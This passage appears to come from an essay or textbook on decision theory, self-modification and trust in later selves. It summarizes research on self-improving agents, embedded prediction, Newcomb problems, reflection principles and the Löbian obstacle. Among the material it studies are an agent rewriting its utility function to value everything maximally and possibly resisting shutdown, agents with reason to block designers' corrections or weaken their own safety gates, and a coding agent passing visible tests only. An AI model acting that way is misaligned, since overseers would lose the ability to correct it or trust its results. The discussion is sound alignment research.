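In less artificial cases, the bound adds up several losses. The agent loses tasks while it is still generating programs, its saved programs may be worse than the ideal ones, and all its attempts may fail. The bound also includes terms for choosing between programs and running them imperfectly. The budget limits how much extra attempts can help. If one attempt in twenty succeeds, the agent needs about 60 attempts to reduce its chance of total failure to 5%, which would use 120 units at the rates above. Better programs are usually rarer, so a higher standard requires more attempts.

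Li and colleagues also analyse an agent with an unreliable validator, which tests each program on *m* random inputs. A wrong program passes with probability 1/2^*m*. Half of the agent's attempts produce a correct program, and with three tests, 1/16 of attempts produce a wrong program that passes. If the agent always uses the program it accepted most recently, that program is wrong with probability (1/16)/(1/2 + 1/16) = 1/9. Generating more programs doesn't reduce this probability, because a wrong program can replace a correct one at any time. Using ten tests reduces it to about 0.1%, so this agent eventually gains more from judging its programs better than from producing more of them.

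Li and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each logical step, so the bounds follow from the stated conditions. The proofs don't show whether a real language agent meets those conditions. The hardest condition to establish is probably that the agent has a steady chance of finding a useful program after any run of failures.

### A limit on how much a learner may change

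An agent can also change what kinds of rule it can learn, for example by switching to a larger model. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, proved a limit on this kind of self-improvement. They study when there is still a guarantee that a learner with enough examples will probably do almost as well as the best rule available to it. The guarantee is *distribution-free* if the same number of examples is enough whatever process generates them.

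The answer depends on *capacity*, measured here by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a set of rules can label in every possible way. Suppose a learner sorts numbers into two groups by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each number. A polynomial of degree 9 has ten adjustable coefficients, so it can match any labels on ten different numbers, even random ones. A perfect fit to ten examples is therefore no evidence that the polynomial will get the next one right. A learner that raises the degree whenever this improves its fit can keep doing so forever, even though each step looks like progress.

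Wang and colleagues prove that the distribution-free guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the whole set of rules the agent could reach has limited capacity. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. An agent might use a single fixed rule at each stage, so that each version has zero capacity, and still be able to move to any other rule. Its successive choices could then fit any data, just as one enormous model could. Changing only how the agent searches through the rules, such as its training algorithm, doesn't remove the problem.

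They propose a safeguard with two gates. A change passes the *capacity gate* only if the new rules belong to a family that the designers fixed in advance and whose capacity is small enough for the amount of data. It passes the *validation gate* only if it clearly reduces the error on separate data. Suppose measured error rates in this family are within 2 percentage points of the true ones, and the designers want every change to lower the true rate by at least 1 point. The measured error must then fall by at least 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points. If it falls from 30% to 25%, the old true rate was at least 28% and the new one is at most 27%. If the best rule in the family has a true error rate of 10%, an agent that starts at a true rate of 30% can make at most 20 such changes.

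The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large models often do far better than such guarantees suggest, so an agent that exceeds the limit will not necessarily fail. An agent on a real computer can also reach only finitely many rules, which technically limits their capacity. But programs of up to a megabyte, or 8 million bits, could have a capacity of about 8 million, and a guarantee based on that figure would require an impractical amount of data. It is therefore more useful to compare the size of the reachable family with the amount of evidence.

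The proof also assumes that the examples come independently from a source that never changes, so it doesn't cover cases like Nadia's, where a rival reacts to what she does. The safeguard works only while the gates stay in place, and an agent that can edit its own gates may find that a weaker one lets through changes it prefers. Wang and colleagues say the gates need outside enforcement, or a rule that every change must preserve the limit. They don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect that enforcement itself.

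### The measure of success

All these methods require a measure of success chosen in advance. Nadia counts dollars, Li and colleagues fix a scoring rule before the tasks begin, and Wang and colleagues fix a way of measuring error. Ruth likewise has to choose between her standards for judging her bet before doing any of these calculations.

Suppose Nadia realises that she also enjoys being at the beach, and that each day there is worth an extra 2 to her. Over her first three days, the beach would have been worth 5, 4 and 3, and her actual choices were worth 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. Her regret for the park falls from 3 to 1, and her regret for the beach rises from 4 to 8. On day 4 she should now go to the beach with probability 8/9 instead of 4/7. Regret matching works equally well with either set of numbers and gives her no reason to prefer either.

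An agent can therefore repeat this kind of self-correction any number of times without fixing a poor measure. If a coding agent's score depends only on the tests it can see, it may learn to write programs that pass those tests but fail on all other inputs, and its regret will be low. An agent that could change its own values could eliminate its regret by valuing every outcome equally.

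## Artificial agents that forecast and rewrite themselves

Whether an agent would change its values to get rid of its regret depends on how it forecasts its future behavior and which values it uses to judge the forecast. People can leave both questions vague, but the designer of an artificial agent has to settle them in its program.

In most theories of learning agents, the agent is outside the world it predicts. It has beliefs about how its surroundings will respond to each action, but none about which action it will take. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) place the agent inside that world. Its hypotheses describe whole *universes*, including both its own actions and how everything else responds.

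### A world model that includes the agent

Suppose a program is about to play one round of a prisoner's dilemma with another program. They earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. The first program assigns an 80% probability to the other being an exact copy of itself. If the other is not a copy, it is unrelated and equally likely to cooperate or defect.

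| Other program | Agent's action | Other's action | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.40 |
| Copy | Defect | Defect | 0.40 |
| Unrelated | Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.05 |
| Unrelated | Cooperate | Defect | 0.05 |
| Unrelated | Defect | Cooperate | 0.05 |
| Unrelated | Defect | Defect | 0.05 |

The agent's *self-model* is the part of these beliefs that assigns probabilities to the agent's actions. Here it gives cooperating a probability of 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.5. The *environment model* assigns probabilities to what the agent will observe after each action. If the agent cooperates, the chance that the other program does too is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. If the agent defects, the chance that the other program cooperates is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

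The agent chooses by comparing expected rewards under the environment model. Cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so it cooperates. It then learns from its own action by ruling out every universe in which it defects. This raises its credence that both programs are cooperating copies from 0.4 to 0.8 before it sees what the other program did.

The self-model is ρ(*a* | *h*), the probability of action *a* after history *h*, and the environment model is ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*), the probability of then observing *e*. The agent replaces ρ(*a* | *h*) with a candidate policy π(*a* | *h*), keeps ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*), and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over time.

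This is a form of evidential decision theory, since the agent counts its own cooperation as evidence about the other program. An agent using causal decision theory would keep a credence of 0.5 that the other program will cooperate, whatever it does itself, so it would value defecting at 2 and cooperating at 1. Meulemans and colleagues object that this treats the action as an intervention from outside the world, when the agent's deliberation is part of the world. A causal decision theorist can agree that an agent's action is good evidence about what a copy will do and still deny that this is a reason to take the action.

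The agent's self-model does not affect its decision. Suppose the agent had been 99% sure that it would defect, with the same beliefs about what kind of program it faced. The chance that the other program cooperates would still be 0.9 if the agent cooperated and 0.1 if it defected, so the agent would still cooperate.

Levi's strong thesis rules out such a self-model, but the agent never uses its credence about the present choice to make that choice. It relies instead on the probabilities of outcomes given each act, as Rabinowicz proposed in order to repair Jeffrey's decision theory. The agent can therefore keep the forecast as a belief without using it as a reason for its choice.

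Comparing every policy over an unlimited future is an enormous task. Meulemans and colleagues also describe a simpler agent that uses its self-model, but only for later choices. It values an action by the formula

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[(1 − γ)*r* + γ*V*(*h*, *a*, *e*)],

where *r* is the next reward, γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, and *V* is the value of acting from then on as the self-model predicts. The agent takes the action with the highest *Q*. This is where Levi drew the line, since the agent ignores any forecast of its present choice and relies on forecasts of its later ones. Professor Procrastinate did the same when he valued accepting a review at 3*p* − 1, with *p* taken from his record.

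Unlike the professor, whose record gave him a reason to decline, this agent uses its record to plan better. Its self-model learns from the record that the agent keeps picking the action that looks best one step ahead. The self-model's forecasts then already include one step of planning, so choosing the best action based on them amounts to looking two steps ahead. As the self-model learns each new pattern, the agent looks further ahead. Under some further assumptions, it eventually chooses almost as well as an agent that plans over the whole future.

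The same kind of learning can change how an agent treats others. Suppose two copies play the dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with a credence of 0.25 that the other is a copy, and thinks that an unrelated program would match its action half the time. With these payoffs, cooperating is better only if the credence in a copy is above 1/2, so both defect. Because their actions match, each agent's credence rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. Both defect again in the second round, which raises the credence to 0.57, so they cooperate from the third round on.

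Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions, including those about itself, converge on the truth if it gives the actual universe a probability above zero. This condition is hard to meet because the actual universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its beliefs. Adding a hypothesis to those beliefs can therefore change the behaviour that the hypotheses must describe. The researchers construct a set of hypotheses that meets the condition, but no computer could run the resulting agent exactly.

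### Actions the agent is sure it will not take

If the agent is certain that it will defect, it gives zero credence to every universe in which it cooperates. It then can't calculate the chance that the other program would cooperate if the agent did, because the result is 0/0, which is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the agent gives every sequence of actions and observations a positive probability. One way to ensure this is for the agent to give some credence to a universe in which everything happens at random.

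The requirement resembles Levi's weak thesis, but its purpose is to keep the agent from dividing by zero, while Levi wanted to leave the principles of choice some options to rule out.

A tiny probability gives the action a value, but that value may not be sensible. Suppose the agent is almost certain that both programs are copies that defect, so defecting is worth about 1. It gives a total credence of one in a million to universes in which it cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2 if the other program always cooperates in those universes, 1 if it acts at random, and 0 if it always defects. The choice depends entirely on how the agent divides that one-in-a-million credence among these possibilities, and it may have almost no evidence about them.

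An agent that has become completely certain of what it will do has the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues define its beliefs about the excluded action as the limit of a series of beliefs, each with slightly less doubt than the one before. Different series have different limits, so the agent's beliefs about what it will do don't determine what it should expect from the excluded action.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show how an agent can choose badly when it judges each action by what it would expect given that it takes that action. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose the best action is worth 10 more than the other, but damage from cosmic rays would subtract 100. Given that it takes the best action, the agent expects to be 90 worse off, so it takes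 the inferior one. A causal decision theorist would not make this mistake, because the action does not cause the damage.

The agent may never discover its mistake, because it never takes the action that would correct it. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs *dogmatic*. They prove that when agents must learn from experience what rewards their actions bring, any policy that doesn't involve chance can be the best choice under some beliefs that the agent's experience never contradicts. For example, a warehouse robot might always turn left because it believes that only a robot in a doomed warehouse would turn right. It could occasionally turn right to test the belief, but random experiments can disable an agent permanently.

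A small amount of uncertainty therefore keeps an option open but does not ensure that the agent evaluates it fairly. Meulemans and colleagues also do not resolve how an agent that models itself could safely change its own goals or way of deciding. Earlier work on that question used agents with a simpler structure.

### Three ways to value a rewritten future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, treat each action as a choice of both what the agent does in the world and which policy or *utility function* it will have next. The utility function assigns a number to each possible history according to how much the agent wants it. A policy specifies what the agent does after every history it might encounter, so learning from experience under the same policy is not self-modification.

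One example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility function rewards it for winning, but the interface has a bug. If the agent types a certain command, its utility function changes to one that gives every outcome the maximum value of 1.

Let *u* and π be the agent's current utility function and policy, and let *u*′ and π′ be the ones it will have after taking an action. Let *h*′ be the history after that action and the next observation. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to value an action.

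| Type of agent | Value of the action |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[*u*′(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′, π)] |
| Ignorant | E[*u*(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′, π)] |
| Realistic | E[*u*(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′, π′)] |

In each row, *V* applies the same rule to the rest of the future. The hedonistic agent judges each later outcome by the utility function it will have at the time, while the other two always use their present one. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep following its present policy, however it modifies itself. The realistic agent predicts its later actions from the policy it is about to install.

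Suppose the agent plays one game a day, values a win at 1 and anything else at 0, and discounts each day by a factor of 0.9. It wins 60% of games when it tries. If it types the command, it will still try today but will never try or win again. Winning 60% of games forever is worth 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6.

| Type of agent | Keep the utility function | Type the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
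| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because afterwards it will value every day at 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy is worth more to such an agent than giving itself this utility function, even if it foresees how its behaviour will change. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to enjoy its new values, and people might find it hard to stop the agent. It might instead not care whether anyone switched it off.

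Its reasoning is an extreme case of "I'll be glad I did it", since it will be glad of anything. The example also shows a danger in Pettigrew's proposal to average the values of present and future selves, because an agent that can choose its later selves' values can shift the average toward the choice it wants. If the hedonistic figure is the later selves' view and the realistic figure is the present self's, typing the command is worth 5.3 with equal weights, which is less than 6. But if the later selves had more than about 57% of the weight, the agent should type it.

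The ignorant agent has no reason to type the command or to avoid it. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is indifferent between self-modifications in general, so it may damage itself by accident. They mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant rover would count the delay as a drawback of the collision, but would not expect to drive any differently afterwards.

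The realistic agent still cares about winning and sees that the command would stop it from winning. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its original policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will act just as well by its original utility function. A policy that acted worse after some observation would lose expected value, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability. The new policy couldn't make up the loss elsewhere, because the original was already optimal, so the agent would not install it. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

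The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a new policy might play terribly after an opening move that the agent never makes. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what every modification would do and that its original policy is already optimal, whereas a real chess program would have plenty of room to improve. The theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the chess software so that it reports false wins, because that changes what the agent observes, not its utility function.

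In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) had already proved a similar result, in which an agent that chooses its next action and policy together never changes its policy. His proof assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption, so their agent stays safe even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. They point out that Hibbard's result shows only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, which is true even of ignorant agents.

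Both results require the agent to discount the future at a constant rate. Professor Procrastinate doesn't, since he gives half weight to everything after the present moment. Writing the review is worth 2 to him when he accepts it, so if he could rewrite himself then, he would install a policy of writing it and would not need a friend to hold his money.

Hibbard also explains why an agent should not use this method to improve its predictions. If it uses its present model of the world to judge whether a different model would serve it better, the result will favour the present model. The agent has to compare models with what it has already observed. But it can judge a change of utility function only by the results it predicts, and it has only its present utility function with which to evaluate them.

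That becomes a serious drawback if the present function is wrong. Realistic agents are safe from some accidents, but they also preserve their designers' mistakes. Suppose the designers realise that the chess agent should sometimes let beginners win. The agent's present utility function would count this only as losing games, so the agent has a reason to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues mention two related problems. An agent that revises its utility function as it learns may have a reason to freeze the one it started with, and an agent that explores at random may have a reason to stop exploring.

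### Rewriting before and after a prediction

Both theorems also assume that the agent's environment does not react to its program. Hibbard rules out an environment that can read the program, and Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's observations depend on its actions in the world and not on its self-modifications. Newcomb's problem breaks this assumption because the predictor responds to the kind of agent it faces.

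*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) uses the usual amounts, with $1,000 in the open box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in the closed one. The predictor in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) is right 99% of the time. With that accuracy, agents that take only the closed box average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while agents that take both average $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

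A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the money is already in place and the second box adds $1,000 whatever the first contains. But suppose the predictor will read the agent's program at noon, and the agent can rewrite it at eleven. The rewrite can still affect what the predictor finds, so by its own causal reasoning the agent should turn itself into one that takes only the closed box. This raises its expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) calls taking one box the *ex ante* optimal policy, the one the agent would have wanted to commit to before the problem began.

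If the chance to rewrite itself comes at half past twelve, the same agent will refuse it. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty by then, so becoming a one-boxer would only cost the agent $1,000.

The causal decision theorist is not *reflectively consistent*, because at eleven o'clock it would give up its own way of deciding. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, calls a decision theory that recommends switching to another "in some sense inconsistent". This inconsistency differs from the professor's because the agent wants money throughout, but by half past twelve it can no longer affect some events that it could affect at eleven.

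Soares and Fallenstein show that an agent able to edit its own flawed decision theory would repair it only partly. Suppose a second predictor read the agent's program at ten. At eleven, the agent can no longer affect that predictor's boxes, so it rewrites itself to take one box from the noon predictor and both boxes from the earlier one. In general, a causal decision theorist that rewrites itself will do well in problems of this kind that begin after the rewrite, but badly in those that began before it.

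They give the same analysis of an agent that is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Before the copying, the agent will rewrite itself to cooperate, since both copies will inherit the change and each will earn 2 instead of 1. If it doesn't do so then, and the copies can rewrite themselves later, neither copy will switch to cooperating. Each treats the other's decision as something it can't affect, although both run the same program and are bound to decide alike.

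An agent that does badly only in problems from its past is still vulnerable, because anyone who has kept its original program can create such a problem at any time. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, a researcher with the original code threatens to release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays a $100 million ransom. The researcher will release the virus only if they predict from the code that the agent will pay. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself first so that it would refuse, but it won't, because it thinks this can't affect a prediction based on its old code. It might even pay $49 million to avoid the change, since once the virus is out, paying the ransom is $50 million cheaper than refusing.

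Evidential decision theorists take one box without rewriting anything, but they are unstable in other problems. Suppose an agent has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal. A researcher knows whether the scandal will happen and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher asks for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. An evidential decision theorist who receives the request will pay, since paying is proof that there is no scandal. Its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that always refuses. If the evidential decision theorist can rewrite itself before the researcher predicts its answer, it should become an agent that refuses.

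Soares and Fallenstein favour an agent that chooses a whole policy, without first taking its observations into account, and treats its choice as determining what every copy or accurate prediction of its program does. Such an agent takes one box, cooperates with its copy and refuses to pay blackmail. But to evaluate an act it doesn't choose, it has to suppose that its program gives an output it doesn't give, and nobody had a fully satisfactory account of how to do this. This is a logical version of the difficulty about excluded actions, which arose earlier for probability.

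An agent that follows causal decision theory may not always need rewriting to take one box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* considers a predictor that works by simulating the agent. If the agent can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation, taking one box may cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Suppose the agent wants the real one to get the money and has only 1% credence that it is the simulation. In expectation, taking one box gains 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and gives up 0.99 × $1,000 = $990, so the agent should take one box. This argument doesn't apply to predictors that use other methods, such as checking how similar agents have behaved.

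### Approving of oneself

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes self-approval as a test of decision theories, because we would expect the correct one "to endorse its own use". If causal decision theory were correct, people who wanted their loved ones to do well in Newcomb's problem would have to keep them from learning the theory.

Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. On their behalf, Yudkowsky compares the reward to an offer of a million dollars for believing that the sky is green. Accepting the offer might be worthwhile, but it wouldn't make the belief true. So the test can't be completely general, because agents who were paid enough to abandon a decision theory would have a reason to do so, however good the theory was.

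But Newcomb's predictor is less arbitrary than Mr Z, whose bonus for acting irrationally depended on Adam's reasons. The predictor considers only which boxes the agent will take, so an agent can take one box for any reason and still expect the million. If an agent wants to replace its way of deciding simply because of the acts it leads to, that is some evidence that the way of deciding is faulty. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a causal decision theorist can still say that the best disposition to have before noon sometimes produces the wrong act afterward.

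Passing the test is much weaker evidence. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want anyone to die. An agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible will refuse a pill that would make it care about people, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Both reason like Everitt's realistic agent, and both approve of themselves. Since nearly any set of values would pass, passing doesn't help us tell good values from bad ones.

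Yudkowsky extends this to ways of deciding and to an agent's initial credences. The causal decision theorist that rewrote itself at eleven would not choose to rewrite itself again, but it will still take both boxes from the predictor that read its program at ten, before the rewrite. The warehouse robot that never turns right will also approve of its policy as long as it keeps its dogmatic belief.

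An agent that misunderstands physics or plays poker badly has a reason to correct the mistake as it becomes more capable, because the mistake gets in the way of what it wants. But an agent with bad values has no such reason, because by those values nothing has gone wrong, and greater intelligence may just make it better at getting what it wants.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano agrees that such faults will not fix themselves, but suggests that designers need not get every setting right in advance. They could build an agent that defers to people's judgements, or to those they would reach after reflection, about how it should decide as well as what it should value. He thinks this is more promising because designers already need the same techniques to make an agent defer to human values. If the agent now wants to defer, valuing the future realistically gives it a reason to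 keep deferring. But designers would have to build in that wish from the start, because an agent without it would see no reason to add it.

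## When a later self can be trusted

An agent that defers to people, or to its own later self, relies on judgements it can't work out in advance. Everitt's realistic agent keeps its utility function, but the proof assumes the agent knows what every self-modification would make it do. Agents rarely know this much. Someone who plans to study a question for a month can't say today what she will conclude. A program choosing a more capable successor can't list all the successor's moves, and would have little need for the successor if it could.

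Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport (2025) count one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't want to modify the other given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times, or a person and an AI system. Philosophers have mostly discussed trust in a later self's beliefs. The corresponding test is whether a person who could find out tomorrow's opinion should adopt it today.

### Adopting tomorrow's belief today

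On Thursday evening, the woman with the bicycle wonders whether it will rain on Friday. She will read the forecast at breakfast, and she expects her credence in rain to be either 0.8 or 0.2 afterwards. If she somehow learned tonight that it would be 0.8, she should raise her credence to 0.8 at once, because at breakfast she will know everything she knows now and the forecast as well. Van Fraassen's Reflection Principle makes this a general requirement:

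Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r*.

Here Cr₀ is the agent's present credence, Cr₁ is its credence at some later time, and *A* is any claim. The agent's present credence in *A*, given that its later credence in *A* will be *r*, should also be *r*. If the woman thinks there is a 1/4 chance that her credence at breakfast will be 0.8 and a 3/4 chance that it will be 0.2, her credence tonight should be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35.

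Van Fraassen first defended the principle in 1984 with an argument about bets. Suppose the woman's credence in rain is 0.5 tonight, but she is certain it will be 0.2 or less at breakfast. Tonight she would pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and at breakfast she would sell it for 20 cents or less, so she would lose at least 30 cents whether or not it rains.

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) replaced the bets with a professional weather forecaster. In the evening, the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain. But his manual for handling overnight data guarantees that his figure will be below 20% by morning, whatever the data are. His evening forecast is defective, since people use it as an estimate of what he will say in the morning. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they might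 come to have. This requirement is weaker than the formula, which picks out one point in the range, but it also covers people whose credences are too vague to average.

### Later selves that know less

Both versions of the principle fail when the later self is in a worse position to judge. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) collects examples from several philosophers. In one, a drug makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take it tomorrow should not be 99% sure today that she can fly. In another, a diner is eating spaghetti but expects to forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti on 10% of evenings. She should not now lower her credence that she is having spaghetti tonight to 0.1.

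A third example involves bad reasoning. Persi, a magician, will tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he says. If he says "heads", the chance that he is right is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. So your current credence in heads, given that you will be certain of heads, should be 0.95, but Reflection requires it to be 1.

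A later self can be unreliable even when its memory is perfect. A traveller's guides toss a fair coin to decide whether to take her to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If they go by sea, they will replace her memories on arrival with memories of the mountains. The coin sends her through the mountains, and while she is looking at them she should be certain that she sees them. After she arrives, her memories will be genuine, but she won't be able to tell, so her credence that she saw the mountains will fall to 1/2.

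Briggs's *Qualified Reflection* requires people to follow the principle only if they are certain that they will learn only truths and that they will *conditionalize*. People conditionalize if, after learning some evidence, their credence in a claim is the credence they previously had in it given that evidence.

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose that either a gloomy forecast or a neighbour's barometer could bring the woman's credence in rain to 0.8. If she will conditionalize, her present credences already make rain 80% likely given either piece of evidence. If she will also learn only truths, then when she hears that her credence will be 0.8, she learns only that she will receive one of these pieces of evidence, so rain is 80% likely given what she has heard. The proof also assumes that she knows her own credences and that the possible bodies of evidence are mutually exclusive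 and cover every case.

The drugged person, the diner, the traveller and Persi's listener can't be certain of both conditions. A scientist in a small town may be in a different position. She thinks she has strong evidence for an important discovery, but she knows that most scientists like her come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. Briggs thinks she should lower her confidence now rather than wait for the contrary evidence, provided she expects that evidence to be sound and not misleading. This seems right, because knowing that such evidence usually turns up is already a reason for doubt.

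Few people can be certain that they will always reason well. For everyone else, Briggs offers *Distorted Reflection*:

Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r* − *D*,

where *D* is how much too high the person expects *r* to be, compared with what their evidence will support. With Persi, *D* is 0.05. It is zero for someone who expects to conditionalize on true evidence, but it can also be zero for someone who expects large errors in both directions that cancel out. Briggs calls the second case a lucky coincidence.

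The formula follows from the laws of probability alone, so it doesn't determine anyone's *D*. People need a record of how their past judgments turned out to estimate it. If someone's late-night certainties have turned out to be right seven times in ten, and she has no better evidence, she should give the next one a probability of about 0.7.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) deals with forgetting by comparing a later self to an advisor. If you defer completely to an advisor's judgement, you should believe what you expect the advisor would believe after hearing any extra evidence you have. The diner can therefore consider what her later self would believe if told about the spaghetti. This doesn't help with the drug, because a drugged self would misjudge the extra evidence too. Once the diner has forgotten the meal, she would do better to defer to her earlier self. Spohn (2023) defends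 a backward-looking counterpart of Reflection.

The argument about bets still applies to people who rightly break the original principle. Before taking the drug, someone would sell for almost nothing a ticket that pays $1 if she can fly, and the next day she would pay 99 cents to buy it back. Briggs replies that this loss reveals self-doubt, a suspicion that her beliefs will be incoherent, rather than incoherence in her current beliefs. She can avoid the loss by leaving her wallet with a friend, as Professor Procrastinate might, without starting to believe that she can fly.

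### Why a proof system can't vouch for itself

Some of the earliest work on trust between artificial agents used proof instead of credences, because designers want to be certain that a program's successors will be safe. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) uses a puzzle in which a program is either asked whether it would like some chocolate, or shown another program's code and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants every program in the chain to accept the chocolate, and accepting it stands for any kind of safe behaviour. Researchers say that a property *tiles* if it repeats from one agent to the next, like a pattern of tiles across a floor.

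A natural design is for the program to accept a successor only after proving that the successor is safe, meaning that it and every program that could follow it will accept the chocolate. Let *T* be the system of axioms and rules that the program uses for its proofs. Suppose the program has to decide whether to accept an exact copy of itself. The copy will accept another program Y only if *T* proves that Y is safe. The original program can't check that proof, because nobody has presented Y yet. To conclude that Y will be safe, it needs the general principle that if *T* proves a program is safe, then that program is safe.

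*T* can't prove this in general, although anyone who relies on *T* presumably believes it. This follows from a theorem by the mathematician Martin Löb. If *T* includes ordinary arithmetic, it can describe its own proofs by encoding them as numbers. Löb's theorem says that if such a *T* proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ. The theorem's proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself, as the Liar does. *L* is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then φ".

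1. Suppose *T* proves "if φ is provable, then φ".
2. If *L* is provable, then *T* can prove both that *L* is provable and that, if *L* is provable, φ. Together these give φ. So *T* can establish "if *L* is provable, then φ is provable".
3. Combining this with step 1, *T* proves "if *L* is provable, then φ".
4. That statement is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has proved *L*.
5. *T* can confirm that *L* is provable, and by step 3 it follows that φ.

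A system that proves "if φ is provable, then φ" for every statement φ also proves that 0 = 1. It is then inconsistent and can prove any program safe, including one that always refuses chocolate. A consistent system can prove this principle only for statements it already proves, so the agent can never use the general principle when it needs it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle* in a 2013 paper, *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI*.

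The program could instead accept successors that use a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is consistent. But if the first program starts ten levels above *T*, it can have only ten generations of successors before they reach *T*. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because any descent from it ends after finitely many steps. Each successor is also able to prove less than its parent, although agents usually modify themselves to become more capable.

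### Two escapes and their costs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two ways for agents to accept successors without losing strength. One uses an endless sequence of systems, *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on. Each system *T*ₙ accepts a proof from the next system only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. This is easy to check for any particular *n*, so every agent in the chain can accept its successor.

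The condition matters because no system in the sequence can prove that *every* number passes the check, which would amount to proving set theory consistent. Without the condition, *T*₀ could copy all its own proofs into *T*₁, and its trust in *T*₁ would become trust in itself. *T*₀ can prove that this self-trust would make it inconsistent, so it also proves that some number must fail the check. The drawback is that an agent using *T*₀ therefore believes set theory is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician thinks is true.

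The other method adds a symbol *k* for a number whose value the system does not specify. A new axiom states that if *k* is greater than 0, then whatever is provable is true once *k* − 1 replaces *k*. If a successor proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for *k* − 1 steps. From outside the system, we can let *k* be as large as we like, so the chain of successors is safe for any number of steps. But the agent never learns whether *k* is positive, so it has to make its conclusions conditional on *k* being positive. It is also unclear what *k* would represent to an agent making real decisions.

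### Proving that there will be a proof

Payor changes what the program has to prove. The original definition counts a program as good if every possible chain of successors from it accepts the chocolate. Under Payor's definition, a program is good if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in the same sense. The new program accepts a successor only if *T* proves that the successor is good by this definition.

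Now the program can accept a copy of itself. It has to prove that the copy accepts chocolate, which is clear from the code, and that the copy accepts only successors that *T* proves to be good, which is true by design. The program doesn't have to prove that those successors will actually be good.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider a similar-looking rule that counts an action as acceptable if it is safe *or* provably acceptable. This rule fails because it directly implies that any provably acceptable action is acceptable, and Löb's theorem then makes every action acceptable. Payor's definition uses "and" instead, so a program that refuses chocolate fails it immediately.

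The new program also accepts the original program and every successor that the original would have accepted. But it doesn't accept a program that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, although such a program may be safe. Payor calls the approach brittle and notes that someone proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

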